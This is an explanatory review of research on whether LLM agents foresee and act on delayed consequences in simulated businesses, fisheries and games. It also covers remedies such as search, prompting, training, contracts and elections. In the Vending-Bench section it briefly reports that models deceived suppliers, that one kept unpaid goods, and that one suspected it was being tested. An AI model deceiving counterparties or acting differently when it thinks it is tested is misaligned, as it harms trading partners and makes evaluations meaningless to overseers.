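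Grok could have learned this quickly by protecting a few customers and comparing them with the rest. A Gemini 4 Argon agent's choices made such a comparison possible. It protected two customers on Day 2, and by Day 10 those two were ordering as much as before, while the other four had cut their orders roughly in half. The agent protected the other four that same morning. This was a far better intervention than anything Grok tried, whether or not the agent had planned it as a test.

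Such cases were rare, and some apparent learning was not a response to customers. Claude Fable 5.1 raised the share of orders under cover by 13 percentage points between Day 14 and Day 88 of its customer-loss quarters, but it raised the share by 26 points in normal quarters, when no customer reacted. So the first increase is not good evidence that it was learning from the customers it lost. Across the nine models, cover rose by only 1.5 points more in customer-loss quarters than in normal ones, and no single model showed a clear difference.

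This comparison starts on Day 14, so it misses anything an agent learned earlier. By then, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon were covering nearly every order. But they also covered most or all orders in normal quarters, so they seem to have been cautious from the start rather than to have reacted to harm.

An agent can also lose a correct diagnosis before using it. Each morning begins with a new conversation, so the agent can rely only on the business records and its own notes. The software rejects notes that are too long, with an instruction to split them up. Gemini 4 Argon fixed the problem on the same day in only 44% of such cases, while every other model did so at least 91% of the time. In 15 of its 54 runs, it went at least 40 consecutive days without saving anything, and it earned far less in those runs than usual.

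### How far the SMB Bench results reach

Bansal and colleagues work for Oro AI, which developed SMB Bench, and their paper is a preprint. All six businesses are versions of one simulated trade, and the researchers chose the rules for how customers and suppliers behave. They also chose tasks in which delayed effects mattered. From 42 candidates, they kept 18: six normal quarters for comparison, and twelve in which an inattentive buyer would lose a meaningful amount in most of the businesses. They dropped tasks in which outside demand fell or produce spoiled sooner, because ignoring these changes cost too little. So the results show how agents cope when delayed harm is serious, but not how often a real buyer would face it.

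The 3.7% figure is also limited because it includes only one kind of response. An agent that traced its lost orders to missed deliveries and then bought more stock would count as not having acted, though buying stock might be a better solution than expensive emergency purchases. The fixed rule itself uses emergency purchases only when they cost little more than the customer pays.

The 21.4% figure may be too low, because agents don't write down everything they work out. Most companies supply only a summary of their models' reasoning. For 91 stocking decisions, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol wrote a reason for holding back in their notes, but the summaries never included it.

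### Naming the problem and still ordering badly

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) separates diagnosis from action more cleanly. An agent manages imports for an electronics company for 26 weeks. It can't directly observe six possible problems, such as port congestion, a failing supplier or a closed canal, and has to infer them from noisy weekly reports. The agent must explain each week's order in writing. Another language model, which can't see the actual problems, then lists those the explanation names.

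To judge the orders fairly, the researchers built a comparison policy that receives exactly the same reports as the agent. Each week, it calculates how likely every hidden problem is, simulates about 200 possible futures, and picks the cheapest action from a short list. A much simpler rule ignores all warning signs and always tops up the stock to the same level. An agent's score shows where its costs fall between the two:

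score = (cost of simple rule − cost of agent) / (cost of simple rule − cost of comparison policy)

In one run, for example, the simple rule cost $9,101, the comparison policy $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Claude therefore scored 562/2,169, or 0.26. It captured about a quarter of what the warning signs were worth. Over 50 scenarios, the four models did about equally well at naming problems and very differently at handling them:

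| Model | Hidden problems named | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 |

The models usually named a problem in the week it began. Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were slightly faster than the others, but on average they would have saved money by ignoring every warning sign and following the simple rule.

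The models sometimes ordered too little and sometimes too much. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 5 recognised that the port was congested and stopped ordering by sea. Later, with no stock and 104 units stuck on the way, it argued that "ordering more now would only add to an already oversized pipeline". Its warehouse was empty for four weeks in a row. DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly identified a canal closure that lasted two weeks, but responded by fixing its freight rate for four weeks, paying for air freight and ordering 80 more units, even though it was selling about 20 a week and already had 117 on the way.

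Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models fail at control rather than at perceiving the state of the world. Part of this is a failure of prediction, though, because an agent can identify a current problem correctly and still be wrong about where its response will lead. Claude identified that the port was blocked but mispredicted the effect on its stock. The comparison policy also has an advantage because it uses the exact probabilities of each problem starting and ending, while the models got only a description in words.

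A product ran out in 24% to 34% of the weeks when the agent had correctly named a problem, depending on the model. But products ran out less often in weeks when the agent had missed the problem, presumably because those problems were milder. Some shortages also resulted from orders placed weeks earlier. The scores are therefore much better evidence than these rates that agents fail to act on the problems they notice.

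None of these agents had to trace harm to its own earlier decisions. The port becomes congested and the canal closes regardless of what the agent orders, and the prompt describes all six kinds of trouble. This makes problems much easier to notice and name than in SMB Bench, where the agent has to suspect that its own missed deliveries are driving customers away.

### Forecasts and follow-up over longer runs

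*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) comes closest of these tests to measuring foresight directly, because the agents must predict the results of their own management. Each agent runs a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million. It sets prices, buys advertising and pays for research, and many of the effects appear only weeks later. Every week, it forecasts how much cash the company will have in four weeks.

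Chen and colleagues compared these forecasts for five models over the first four weeks. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20, which went bankrupt in every run. This fits the idea that foresight helps an agent succeed, but the evidence has the same weakness as the correlations in GovSim, because strong models do better than weak ones at most things.

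Only 3 of the 16 models ever finished with more than their starting cash. In their best runs, Claude Fable 5 ended with $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt in its other two runs, around day 190. A simple program with fixed prices and a few customer groups made $15.8 million. This comparison is harsher than SMB Bench's because the researchers tried many settings for the program and reported the best.

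The long horizon can't be the only difficulty, because when Chen and colleagues shortened the run to 50 days, every model they tested still lost money. The software around the model also mattered a great deal. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse when they ran in their makers' own coding tools, where they took far fewer steps per simulated day.

The score counts only the cash at the end, so customers have no value to the agent after day 500. GPT-5.6 Sol's best run had no customers left by day 420, and Claude Opus 4.8's best run lost all its customers around the middle of the run. An agent with perfect foresight might also let its customers go near the end, just as a sole owner would empty the lake in the last month. So we can't count every loss of customers in this simulation as a mistake.

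*RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracked what agents looked up, what they decided and whether they revisited those decisions later. Seven models ran a simulated supermarket for up to 180 days, and only GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept it open to the end. GPT-5.5 finished with the highest net worth, about 24,400, below its starting budget of 30,000.

GPT-5.5 consulted all the important records before 97% of its orders and price changes, but its prices were still about 18% away from the researchers' estimate of the most profitable ones. We can't tell from how often it consulted the records whether it misread or ignored them.

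The choice of supplier is a better test of whether agents consider later effects. A supplier's price is visible at once, while poor quality shows up later in returned goods and bad reviews. Across all models, agents chose the cheapest supplier 56% of the time and the best one 21.5% of the time. With five suppliers per product, random choice would have picked the best one 20% of the time. The best supplier isn't always worth its price, but quality seems to have had little influence on these choices.

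Agents also often failed to return to products they had recently dealt with. GPT-5.5 took further action on a product within seven days in 44% of cases and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 73%, compared with 99% for a rule-based policy written by the researchers. Unlike the comparison policy in STOCKTAKE, this policy could see information hidden from the agents, so its final net worth of about 131,500 shows what was possible in the simulation but doesn't measure how much the agents lost through bad decisions.

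### What a bank balance can show

The best-known test of this kind, *Vending-Bench* (2025) by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, reports only how much money an agent makes running a simulated vending machine. Each task was easy, but the agents often did worse as a run went on, which the researchers described as a lack of long-term coherence. The models tested were from early 2025 or before.

Their company, Andon Labs, now runs a harder version, *Vending-Bench 2*, which covers a simulated year and ranks models by their final bank balance. According to Epoch AI's summary of the test, also titled *Vending-Bench 2*, it adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Agents start with $500, and in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537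 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. Current models can therefore keep a small simulated business profitable for a year, though Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would earn about $63,000.

These balances don't measure how much an agent foresaw. Andon Labs reports that all three newly tested models deceived their suppliers, and that GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. An agent can therefore earn more by haggling or cheating, without getting better at predicting demand. *AutoVend* (2026), which describes another vending-machine simulation, likewise warns that final results alone are weak evidence of why agents succeed or fail.

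Claude Fable 5.2 came third in SMB Bench but twelfth in Vending-Bench 2, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, which cites a post by Andon Labs. The model suspected that it was in a test and remembered details from the paper about the test. When a supplier went out of business, it took this for a trap. It also placed only small orders, so it never got wholesale prices. Its low rank may reflect its suspicion and small orders more than an inability to plan.

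### Noticing, attributing or acting?

The simulations test different parts of the path from harm to response:

| Simulation | What researchers measured besides the final result | Where agents fell short |
|---|---|---|
| SMB Bench | Written explanations for lost orders, and the response | Finding their own part in the harm, and acting on their notes |
| STOCKTAKE | Hidden problems named each week | Choosing a response of the right size |
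| CEO-Bench | Forecasts of cash four weeks ahead | Forecasting, in the weaker models |
| RetailBench | Records consulted, choices made and follow-up | Using evidence about quality, and following up |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Mainly the money earned | Unclear from the balance alone |

Agents fail least often at noticing problems. They named at least 84% of the hidden problems in STOCKTAKE, and in SMB Bench they wrote about empty shelves and shrinking orders. RetailBench is a partial exception, because the weaker models tested there often made decisions without checking important records.

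Agents respond poorly to delayed harm in every study that measures their response separately from whether they noticed the harm. In SMB Bench, they do so even when the problem is obvious and the remedy is simple. The agents did not raise their orders in 42 of the 50 cases where their own notes called for more stock, and they did not fully respond within three days in 57 of the 69 quarters with a correct explanation for the lost orders.

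SMB Bench is the only one of these studies that measures whether agents trace delayed harm to their own decisions. Even more of its runs fell short because the agent didn't make this link than because it didn't act. In 254 of the 323 quarters (79%), the agent never wrote the link down. Some of these agents had no need to, because they had protected their customers from the start. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon usually did this, but the other seven models still made the link in no more than 28% of their quarters.

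The averages also combine two kinds of agent. Grok 4.7 linked the harm to its own decisions in 26 of its 36 quarters (72%), by far the highest rate, but never responded fully within three days. The other eight models made the link in 43 of 287 quarters (15%) and responded in 12 of those 43 (28%). So for most models, attributing delayed harm to their own decisions is the step that fails most often. Following its notes more faithfully would have given GPT-6 Astra more broccoli to sell, but Claude Opus 5.5 would still have lost customers from Day 33 to Day 71 because it had recorded the wrong cause in its notes.

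## What makes agents give later consequences their weight?

GPT-6 Astra had written down that its broccoli kept selling out, so better knowledge alone would not have fixed its orders. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that failures like this happen because a language model that reasons step by step picks whichever action looks best at that moment, without weighing later consequences.

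### The best-looking step

They call this a step-wise greedy policy. In a situation s, the agent gives each available action a a score û(s, a) and takes the action with the highest score:

π(s) = argmaxₐ û(s, a)

An agent that scores only the current step can't choose a step for what it makes possible later, however carefully it reasons to arrive at the score. To plan, an agent has to compare whole sequences of actions.

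Suppose that one person owns the lake, has two months left to fish, and is considering three catches for the first month. Whatever fish remain will double, and the owner will take all of them in the second month:

| First month's catch | Lake in the second month | Second month's catch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tons | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 80 tons | 40 | 40 | 120 |
| 50 tons | 100 | 100 | 150 |

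A greedy owner compares 100, 80 and 50 and empties the lake, while a planner compares 100, 120 and 150 and takes 50 tons. The GPT-4o-mini king in Borah's game chose like the greedy owner when it gave up its future income for an extra $4.50.

Considering more options doesn't necessarily help. In beam search, an agent keeps several partial plans and drops those with the lowest scores so far. An owner with room for two plans would keep those that catch 100 and 80 tons in the first month and drop the best overall plan before looking at the second month. Wang and colleagues prove that this can happen with any fixed number of plans. They also prove that a greedy agent can end up with nothing when a better plan would have earned an arbitrarily large amount, and that looking just one step ahead avoids some of these losses.

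These proofs concern the worst case, and they depend on a score that leaves out the future. If the owner scored each first catch by the total it leads to, picking the highest score would be correct. A language model can also write out the next few months before it answers, and its choice then takes them into account. Testing is therefore needed to find out whether a particular model reasons greedily.

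### Trying out the future before acting

Wang and colleagues tested it with questions that an agent answers by following links in a database of facts. To find out where a film's director studied, for example, the agent follows a link from the film to the director, then another to the university. Some links look relevant but don't lead to the answer. The agents' part of the database always contained a correct path, so missing information couldn't explain a failure.

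Agents that chose step by step often took a misleading link at the start. When the researchers forced a correct first step, the methods did equally well, and when they forced a misleading one, every method failed. The first choice therefore accounted for most of the difference between the methods.

Their remedy, FLARE, makes the agent search through possible futures before each action:

1. The model proposes a small number of possible actions.
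2. The software simulates what could follow each one, three steps deep by default.
3. A language model compares the simulated paths and scores each path as a whole.
4. The software credits these scores to the actions that began the paths.
5. The agent takes the action with the best average, and then starts again from the new situation.

To decide which action to simulate next, the software picks the one with the highest value of

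Q(a) + c × √(ln N / (Nₐ + 1)).

Q(a) is the average score of the paths that began with action a, N is the number of simulations so far, Nₐ is the number that began with a, and c is a constant. After 20 simulations, an action tried once gets a bonus of 1.22c and an action tried 15 times gets 0.43c. The search therefore favours actions with high average scores but keeps returning to those it has rarely tried.

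The last step of the method matters because a short search treats the last month it covers as the end, even when more months follow. Suppose the lake's owner has three months left but looks only two months ahead. The best two-month plan is to take 50 tons and then 100, which would leave nothing for the third month. If the owner carries out only the first catch and then plans again, the new plan includes the third month, and the owner takes 50, 50 and 100 tons.

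Wang and colleagues compared FLARE with three simpler methods. The first column below gives the average over four models on the question set with the lowest scores, and the other two combine several question sets:

| Method | Correct answers | Misleading first step | Recovery after the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 59.8% | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 63.3% | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Simple lookahead | 66.5% | 23.6% | 22.4% |
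| FLARE | 71.8% | 17.8% | 29.7% |

Llama-3.1-8B with FLARE beat the much stronger GPT-4o, which worked step by step, in five of six comparisons and practically tied with it in the sixth. But all four models date from 2024, and newer ones may need the method less. On ALFWorld, a set of household chores described in text, FLARE raised success from 61.3% to 77.8%. A model trained by trial and error to think before acting reached 77.4% without search.

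Search improves an agent's predictions without changing its values. It also needs a model of the situation, which is harder to supply when other agents are involved. The best catch at a shared lake depends on what the neighbours will do, so the same search can lead to restraint or a large catch, depending on what the agent assumes about them. Likewise, a produce buyer that doesn't realise its customers may react to missed deliveries would simulate customers who keep ordering.

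### A reminder in the prompt

Adding a sentence to the prompt takes almost no effort by comparison. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) tried this with small open models in 30-round prisoner's dilemmas with the usual payoffs. The prompt already included the number of rounds and the goal of maximising the total score. Even so, the reasoning model Qwen3-8B often calculated only one round ahead. In one case, it let p be the chance that its opponent would cooperate. Cooperating then earns 3p points on average, and defecting earns 5p + (1 − p), or 4p + 1, which is always more.

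The algebra is correct, but it treats p as fixed. One opponent, a "generous" program, always cooperates after the agent cooperates, but it cooperates in only about 31% of rounds against an agent that always defects. Against this opponent, steady cooperation therefore earns 3 points a round and steady defection about 2.2.

The added sentence was a reminder that the choice with the highest payoff in one round may not give the highest total. Jung and colleagues measured how much more often a model cooperated with generous opponents than with "extortionate" ones, programs designed to earn more than their partner. The reminder raised this difference from 53 to 80 percentage points for Qwen3-8B. Llama-3.1-8B, a conventional model, cooperated slightly more with the extortionate opponents, and the reminder only narrowed that gap from 12 points to 10.

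Jung and colleagues conclude that the reminder restores cooperation in reasoning models, but they tested it on only one model of each kind. Their main table also compares Qwen3-8B's result with the reminder to the average of three reasoning models without it. This makes the gain look like 51 points, but Qwen3-8B itself improved by 27.

The results against extortionate opponents also raise doubts about what the model learned from the reminder. These opponents never cooperate right after a defection, but sometimes do after the agent has cooperated. Calculating from the probabilities that Jung and colleagues publish, always cooperating with the harsher program earns about 1.9 points a round in the long run, while always defecting earns 1, so an agent interested only in its own total should put up with being exploited. Qwen3-8B's cooperation with these opponents quickly collapsed, with or without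 the reminder. Retaliating was not unreasonable, because the model could not have known that the programs would never give in. But its behaviour fits a simple rule of being kind to kind partners at least as well as it fits a calculation of long-run totals.

The reminder did not change the agent's goal, which was already the total score, and it contained no information about the opponent. It can only have prompted the model to think about later rounds. The universalization sentence in GovSim, by contrast, gave the agents the amount they could safely catch.

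In *Navigating Social Dilemmas with LLM-based Agents via Consideration of Future Consequences*, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) also try to make agents look further ahead. Psychologists use "consideration of future consequences" to mean how heavily a person weighs distant outcomes against immediate ones, so an instruction based on it would affect the agent's values more than its forecasts. Tewolde and colleagues cite this work as an example of steering agents by prompting, and object that such methods depend on well-meaning users or developers; someone who profits from a greedy agent can omit the instruction.

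### Training on what happened later

Bansal and colleagues tried to build the right behaviour into the model itself by training Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, to buy produce in the SMB Bench simulation. They used four of the six simulated wholesalers for training and the fifth to improve the instructions, and kept the sixth for the final test.

Copying successful agents did not work. The researchers first trained an older model, Qwen3.6-35B, on 65,235 actions from 44 profitable runs. It got better at predicting the next recorded action, but it did poorly when it took over a business on Day 60. Formatting errors or overlong output broke down 17 of its 24 attempts, and none of the 24 beat the run it had taken over. The researchers suspect the records were poor examples to copy because they leave out most of the reasoning behind the actions.

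They then let the new model practise. The software restored a recorded business to a morning between Day 60 and Day 85, and the model ran it to the end of the quarter four times. Each attempt earned a reward of 1 if it finished with more profit than the recorded run, and 0 if it didn't. The training used the formula

advantage = (reward − average reward) / average reward.

If one attempt in four succeeds, the average reward is 0.25. The successful attempt gets an advantage of 3 and the others get −1, so training makes the choices in the successful attempt more likely and the others less likely. An order on Day 60 can therefore get credit for effects that appear on Day 89. The model can't learn anything from a group whose four attempts all succeed or all fail, which happened in half of the 16 groups.

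The researchers also tried using profit in dollars as the reward. A breakdown counted as a loss of $65,000, so any attempt that reached the end scored far higher than one that didn't, even if it earned far less than the recorded run. Under this reward, 69% of attempts reached the end, compared with 94% under the simpler one.

For the final test, the trained and untrained models each ran the sixth business for 12 quarters with identical instructions:

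| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the effects of empty shelves | 84.7% | 85.6% |
| Protected every customer from the first day | 10 of 12 quarters | 12 of 12 |
| Withdrew protection, per quarter | 5.8 times | 1.0 times |
| Lost more than $10,000 | 3 of 12 quarters | 1 of 12 |
| Average profit | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |

The trained model recognised the problem about as often as before training but stuck to its response much more consistently. In the untrained model's worst quarter, a customer placed a normal order for onions after an incomplete delivery. From this, the model concluded that protecting customers was a waste of money, and it issued 31 commands over two days to switch protection off. The resulting shortages cost it $4,177 in lost future orders.

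The researchers had worked out from the records of the first four businesses that protection was worthwhile and had written this into the instructions, so neither model had to discover it. The trained model also never withdrew protection in normal quarters, when customers don't react to missed deliveries. It lost $3,557 on average in those quarters, while GPT-6 Astra, working from the original prompt, made $5,218. So the training mainly got the model to keep a commitment without outside enforcement, but didn't teach it to judge when the commitment was useful.

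The effect of training on profit is uncertain. The trained model earned $1,489 more on average, with a standard error of $1,133, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about $800 to a gain of about $3,800. The evidence that better instructions raise profit is stronger. When the untrained Qwen3.8-27B took over businesses on Day 60, giving it formulas for estimating hidden demand and advice from wholesalers raised its profit by $959, with a standard error of $332.

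Keeping the promise to customers also became expensive. The trained model spent $11,868 a quarter on emergency purchases, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra. Almost 90% of that spending was on days when the model could have accepted open wholesale offers on credit. The instructions contributed to this by discouraging the model from holding more stock than would sell before its price dropped. The model kept 0.89 days of stock on average, while deliveries took 1.32 days. In 5 of the 12 quarters, it ran short of money to pay for the protection it had promised.

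### Contracts that bring the cost forward

An agent needs less foresight if a selfish choice immediately leaves it worse off. Besides the repeated games and public records described earlier, Tewolde and colleagues tested two arrangements that work this way.

The first is a contract. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. Suppose both players sign a contract under which a lone defector pays the other player 2 points:

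| Own move | If the other cooperates | If the other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 2 (0 without the contract) |
| Defect | 1 (3 without the contract) | 1 |

Cooperating now earns one point more whatever the other player does, so a selfish player should cooperate even if the game is never repeated.

The second arrangement is a mediator, a program that follows a public plan and makes the move for any player who asks it to. For example, it could cooperate if both players use it and defect if only one does. If the other player uses the mediator, a player earns 2 points by using it too, but only 1 by staying out and defecting. If the other player stays out, the mediator defects, as a selfish player would have done anyway.

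Repeating the game raised the average payoff from 0.07 to 0.59, where 1 stands for full cooperation. Mediators raised it to 0.70 and contracts to 0.80. The agents wrote the contracts and the mediators' plans themselves and voted on them, so one good proposal could be enough for the whole group. Under 94% of the contracts proposed in the public-goods game, a player could never do better by free-riding than by cooperating fully.

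Agents could still fail to use a good arrangement. GPT-4o often declined to use the winning mediator and scored only 0.24. Contracts didn't ensure a fair split either. Gemini 3 Flash, with its reasoning off, averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56, and Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too generous in these games.

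A contract binds an agent's later choices by changing the rewards for them. The agent doesn't have to predict better or care more about others, but someone has to enforce the contract. In these games, the software enforced it, and there was no stock that could run out. If the five fishers agreed to pay a fine of $1,000 for every ton they caught above 10 in a month, the fine would cancel the profit from overfishing a full lake. But the safe catch shrinks with the stock, so they could still empty a depleted lake without paying a fine. Whoever writes the contract still needs to understand how the fish stock grows.

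### Elected leaders and successful neighbours

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) added elections to GovSim. At the start of each round, four candidates propose a policy and the other agents vote. The winner's policy appears in every agent's prompt, but each agent still decides privately how much to take. Runs last up to six rounds, and the remaining stock grows by a random factor between 1 and 3.

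Across all models and settings, groups with elected leaders took 55.4% more of the resource in total than groups without leaders, and they survived 128.6% longer. In the largest groups, which had 20 agents run by GPT-4.1, the resource lasted 5.6 rounds on average with elections but never lasted past the first round without a leader.

The candidates differed from ordinary agents in one important respect, because the researchers had assigned them values. Some prompts described a candidate who cares about the group and others one who cares mainly about itself. Faulkner and colleagues also tested fixed leaders of each type. For groups of eight GPT-4o agents with an instruction to be truthful, the results were:

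| Leader | Total catch | Rounds survived (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 1.9 |
| Elected | 179 | 4.5 |
| Fixed, wants to outdo others | 101 | 1.1 |
| Fixed, self-interested | 165 | 3.2 |
| Fixed, puts others first | 182 | 5.2 |
| Fixed, values self and group | 221 | 5.8 |

A fixed leader that valued both itself and the group did better than elected leaders did on average. The vote seems to have helped mainly by keeping bad leaders out, since candidates instructed to outdo the others often got no votes. But some of the advantage over leaderless groups may come from adding agents instructed to care about the group. Elections among candidates without assigned values would separate the two effects.

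A leader's policy isn't binding, but it can make the other agents more predictable because, unlike in the original GovSim, all the agents see the same proposal before they take anything.

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues let groups of agents develop their own norms, or shared expectations about how to behave. The agents get no description of how actions lead to payoffs. They see how some of their neighbours acted and fared, can pay to punish one of them, and then propose a norm in plain language and vote on it. Gupta and colleagues report that cooperation can develop this way and that models differ systematically in how well they sustain it.

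Learning from successful neighbours could replace foresight, because an agent can adopt a good habit without knowing why it works. It can also spread a bad one. In simpler simulations without language models, Gupta and colleagues have agent i copy agent k with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−δ(Pₖ − Pᵢ))),

where Pₖ and Pᵢ are the two agents' payoffs, and δ, which is not a discount factor here, sets how strongly payoffs influence the choice. Suppose that one fisher takes 20 tons while another takes 10. With δ at 0.1, the moderate fisher copies the greedy one with a probability of 73%, because the damage to the lake hasn't yet affected anybody's income. If the neighbours punish the greedy fisher by more than 10 tons' worth, the moderate fisher becomes the better example. Punishment therefore makes a delayed cost visible early enough for others to learn from it.

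### Laws that agents drafted and voted down

In the experiments with leaders and norms, an agent could ignore what the group had chosen. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let agents at GovSim's lake make laws that the software enforces. After each harvest, agents can propose laws, written as short programs, that cap catches, move money, or remove an agent from the group. The software tests each proposal on a copy of the simulation, shows the agents a summary of its effects, and holds a vote. A law that passes runs every month from then on.

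Each of the five agents needs 7 tons of fish a month. An agent that can't cover this from its catch or savings starves and leaves the simulation. Rehm ran eight models five times in each of three settings, and counted a run as a success if it lasted 12 months and nobody starved:

| Lake's capacity | Safe monthly catch at the end | Needed for five | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
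| Stays at 100 | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Falls to 65 | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Falls to 56 | 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

Even the gain in the first row could be due to chance, since it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

In the harshest setting, the lake can feed only four agents in the long run. The agents evidently saw this, because they often drafted laws to remove a member. But when the preview named the agent who would be removed, the law almost never passed. Across all three settings, removal laws made up 16.9% of proposals, and 1.6% of them passed, compared with 35.4% of catch limits. Rehm concludes that the groups failed because they voted down the laws that would have saved them.

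That conclusion is too strong, because only 15% of groups succeeded in another condition, where a single agent could enact laws without a vote and every law to remove a member took effect. Four agents need 28 tons a month, which is exactly the safe catch. If they take 29 tons once and 28 a month after that, the lake falls to 54, 52, 48, 40 and 24 tons, and then they run out of fish. Unless they have savings, they can't stop the decline without somebody going hungry.

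A vote against such a law isn't necessarily short-sighted either. An agent that the group removes gains nothing from the lake's survival. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own proposals 85% of the time when they turned out to remove somebody else, and 3% of the time when they removed Qwen itself. Other agents may have thought it wrong to expel a peer, and many expressed ethical concerns. Their values were also easy to change. In a separate test with a fixed law, adding one sentence could raise agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5% to 91%.

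Rehm also tested whether the timing of the harm affected the vote by showing the models different versions of one law. The law got 8% of the votes when the preview named an agent who would be removed immediately, and 55% when the removal would come only in a later crisis. Showing the models the full program didn't close this gap, although most of them correctly described the removal in their own words. They foresaw the harm but gave it less weight because it was distant, was uncertain or didn't fall on a named agent. Each of these explanations calls for a different remedy, and we can't tell from these two versions which one applies.

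Two changes each raised the success rate in the harshest setting from 2.5% to 27.5%. When the models could reason at length, they proposed and passed more laws to remove members, and all 11 successful groups had become smaller. When the group instead had a treasury of 100 tons' worth of savings, 10 of the 11 successful groups kept all five members. The lake falls short of the group's needs by at most 7 tons a month, or 84 tons over 12 months, so the treasury could have covered the whole gap. But the agents had to pass a law to use it and still keep their catches within the safe limit. In 29 of the 40 runs with the treasury, the group starved or exhausted the lake.

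## What do these limits mean for agents in real use?

Companies now give agents work that would take a person many hours. The best-known measure of how long a task agents can complete doesn't test whether they can foresee what their decisions will lead to weeks later.

### Long tasks and late consequences

METR, which evaluates AI models, times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which that chance is one half. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's data from 2026 suggest a doubling time of three to four months since 2024. In May 2026, METR estimated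 the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent works on it. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The horizon also doesn't measure the delay between an action and its consequence. A fisher at the lake can work out a safe catch in about a minute, but a group that takes one ton too many each month won't run out of fish until the sixth month. Debugging a large program might take an expert 16 hours, but the expert can often test each fix within seconds.

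The two quantities overlap somewhat. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems. Making sense of these problems requires remembering what has already been tried and, to some extent, working out which action caused which effect. But the tasks are self-contained and software can check the results, so harm that would appear a week later can't lower the score. METR also counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A year at the lake consists of twelve short decisions that each change the next, so it fits neither description.

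A 50% success rate is also too low a standard for decisions that can do permanent damage. A 99% horizon would be more relevant, but METR doesn't report one, because measuring it would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

### A shop with real customers

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Anthropic and Andon Labs had a version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, run a small, real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop lost money in the first phase, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7. In that phase, Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with the customers, who were Anthropic employees.

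Anthropic reports that Claudius's steepest loss came from buying a large number of metal cubes and pricing them below what it had paid. Claudius had quoted prices without doing any research. Avoiding the loss required little foresight, since comparing the purchase and sale prices would have revealed it.

Discounts are a better example of a delayed cost. A discount pleases one customer immediately, but it gives others an argument for paying less, and many customers talked Claudius into reducing their prices by citing earlier discounts. One employee questioned the 25% discount for Anthropic staff, since they made up "99% of your customers". Claudius agreed and announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

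This resembles the behavior of the agents in SMB Bench that wrote sensible notes and didn't follow them. But Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to grant requests, so it may have prioritized pleasing the customer over the shop's later income. Anthropic also describes learning and memory as substantial problems, so Claudius may have lost track of its plan. We can't tell from the shop's results which explanation is right.

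The second phase went much better, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic had replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It had also added tools, including an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost and payment links that let Claudius collect money before ordering. One of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to check the price and delivery time of a new product with its research tools before giving a quote. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic.

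A procedure like this can replace foresight, because an agent that always checks first doesn't need to predict the damage from a careless quote. But we can't say how much of the improvement came from procedures and how much from better models, because Anthropic changed both during the same period and its employees were also getting tired of haggling. Running the old model with the new procedures, and the new model without them, would separate the effects of the two changes.

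Adding a supervisor helped less. Anthropic gave Claudius a manager agent, Seymour Cash, partly to stop it from giving so much away. The number of discounts fell by about 80%, but Seymour tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credits, which cost the shop the entire sale. Seymour also approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. Anthropic notes that both agents used the same model and shared many blind spots.

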